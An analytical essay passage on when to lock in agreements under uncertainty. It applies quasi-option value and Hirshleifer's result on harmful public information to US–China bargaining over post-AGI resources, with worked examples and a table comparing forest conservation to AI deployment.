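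A further problem with a much longer pause is that it may itself require irreversible decisions. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then takes its time deciding what to do with its future. According to the encyclopedia entry *Long reflection*, critics reply that making humanity so safe would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions on matters such as global government, colonising space and enhancing human minds. The reflection was supposed to inform those decisions. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose raises a milder version of this problem, since a body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might be hard to abolish.

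### When news can do harm

Free information never harms a single planner, but in 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that public information can leave everyone in a group worse off if it arrives before they have insured one another.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example of such insurance. Two people know that one of them will get 100 units of wealth and the other 25, and each is equally likely to get the larger amount. Their satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, so each values the gamble as much as a certain 56.25 units. If they agree to share equally, each gets 62.5. But if someone announces the winner before they sign, the winner will refuse to share. The prospect of an early announcement therefore makes each of them worse off by the equivalent of 6.25 units. Neither can avoid this loss by ignoring the news,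 because the other will still act on it.

Forethought, a research organisation, considers a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of using advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of resources, each country would be as happy with a guaranteed 100 units as with this gamble. An equal division would give each 5,000.

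Let p be one country's chance of winning. The gain from an agreement is whatever remains after giving each country the smallest amount it would accept in place of the gamble:

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Leader's chance of winning | Gain from an agreement | Would the leader accept half? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | Yes |
| 90% | 6,016 | Yes |
| 95% | 3,688 | No |
| 99% | 879 | No |

The gain from an agreement is greatest when neither country knows who will win. This gain is a concave function of p, so news about who will win lowers it on average, just as better information lowers what the planner gains by clearing the forest now instead of waiting. Forethought concludes that the expected gain can only shrink with time and that both countries should prefer the earliest possible agreement. The weaker country could offer the stronger one a larger share to compensate it for the bargaining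 power it would have gained by waiting.

This overstates the urgency. Suppose that news will soon raise one country's chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent, and that nobody knows which country it will be. The expected gain from an agreement falls by 39 percent, from 9,800 to 6,016, mostly because the leader would now do better without one. But an agreement after the news would still divide the whole 10,000. If the countries shared the gain equally, the leader would get about 6,989 and the other 3,011. Before the news, each country would value an even chance of those two amounts the same as a certain 4,587, only 8 percent less than the 5,000 it would get by signing now. The countries lose much more if they wait until the winner is nearly certain, when there is almost nothing left to trade. They need to sign before that point, but not necessarily at the first opportunity.

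Unlike quasi-option value, the result also depends on risk aversion. If both countries cared only about the average amount of resources they would receive, each would value the gamble at about 5,000 and neither would gain from an agreement.

Any such agreement would be hard to enforce, because whichever country pulled ahead would want to break it. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace, with each able to punish the other's small violations, or that they could jointly design and build an AI system to enforce the terms. Forethought is more hopeful than not that something like this could work, but nobody has tested these mechanisms. The AI system enforcing the terms would have to be open to inspection by a rival, and a country might develop the decisive technology in secret.

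The main objection to signing early is the original argument for waiting, that people would be making permanent choices before they understood them. When the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth in the 1990s, most people sold theirs almost at once for very little. Forethought proposes safeguards, including a cap on how much of their future resources people could commit, perhaps 10 percent, and a power to cancel agreements that were clearly unwise when the parties signed them. It also points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. But a review brings back some of the problem that signing early was meant to avoid, since the country that is stronger by then will demand better terms.

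News about who will win destroys agreements, but news about what resources are good for, or which uses would be harmful, helps people write better ones. Countries could therefore reach an early agreement on how to divide resources and leave open what to do with them, which is close to one of Forethought's suggestions. Quasi-option value still applies to the choices they leave open, provided that later decision-makers can use what they learn.

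### The forest and AI compared

| Assumption | Forest | AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The action is irreversible | Nobody can restore an old forest quickly | True of published weights. Developers can withdraw hosted models, but at a cost that rises as institutions come to depend on them |
| Waiting keeps every option open | The planner can open the mine later | Not always. A treaty to restrict AI may become impossible to verify, and people die while benefits are delayed |
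| News arrives without the action | Hydrologists can study floods while the trees stand | Partly. Tests reveal some dangers before release, but others appear only in use, and newer models are harder to monitor |
| Whoever learns also decides | The planner reads the survey and chooses | Developers hold much of the evidence, and governments see only some of it |
| One planner controls the action | The forest has one owner | Several states and companies can act. Whether a pause is stable depends on the cost and risk of catastrophe, the size of the prize and the gap between rivals |
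| The later decision-maker chooses well | The same planner decides by the same standard | Uncertain, and least likely when the news is bad |
| More information never does harm | True, because the planner can ignore it | True for a single decision-maker. News about who will win can prevent agreements that would have helped everyone |
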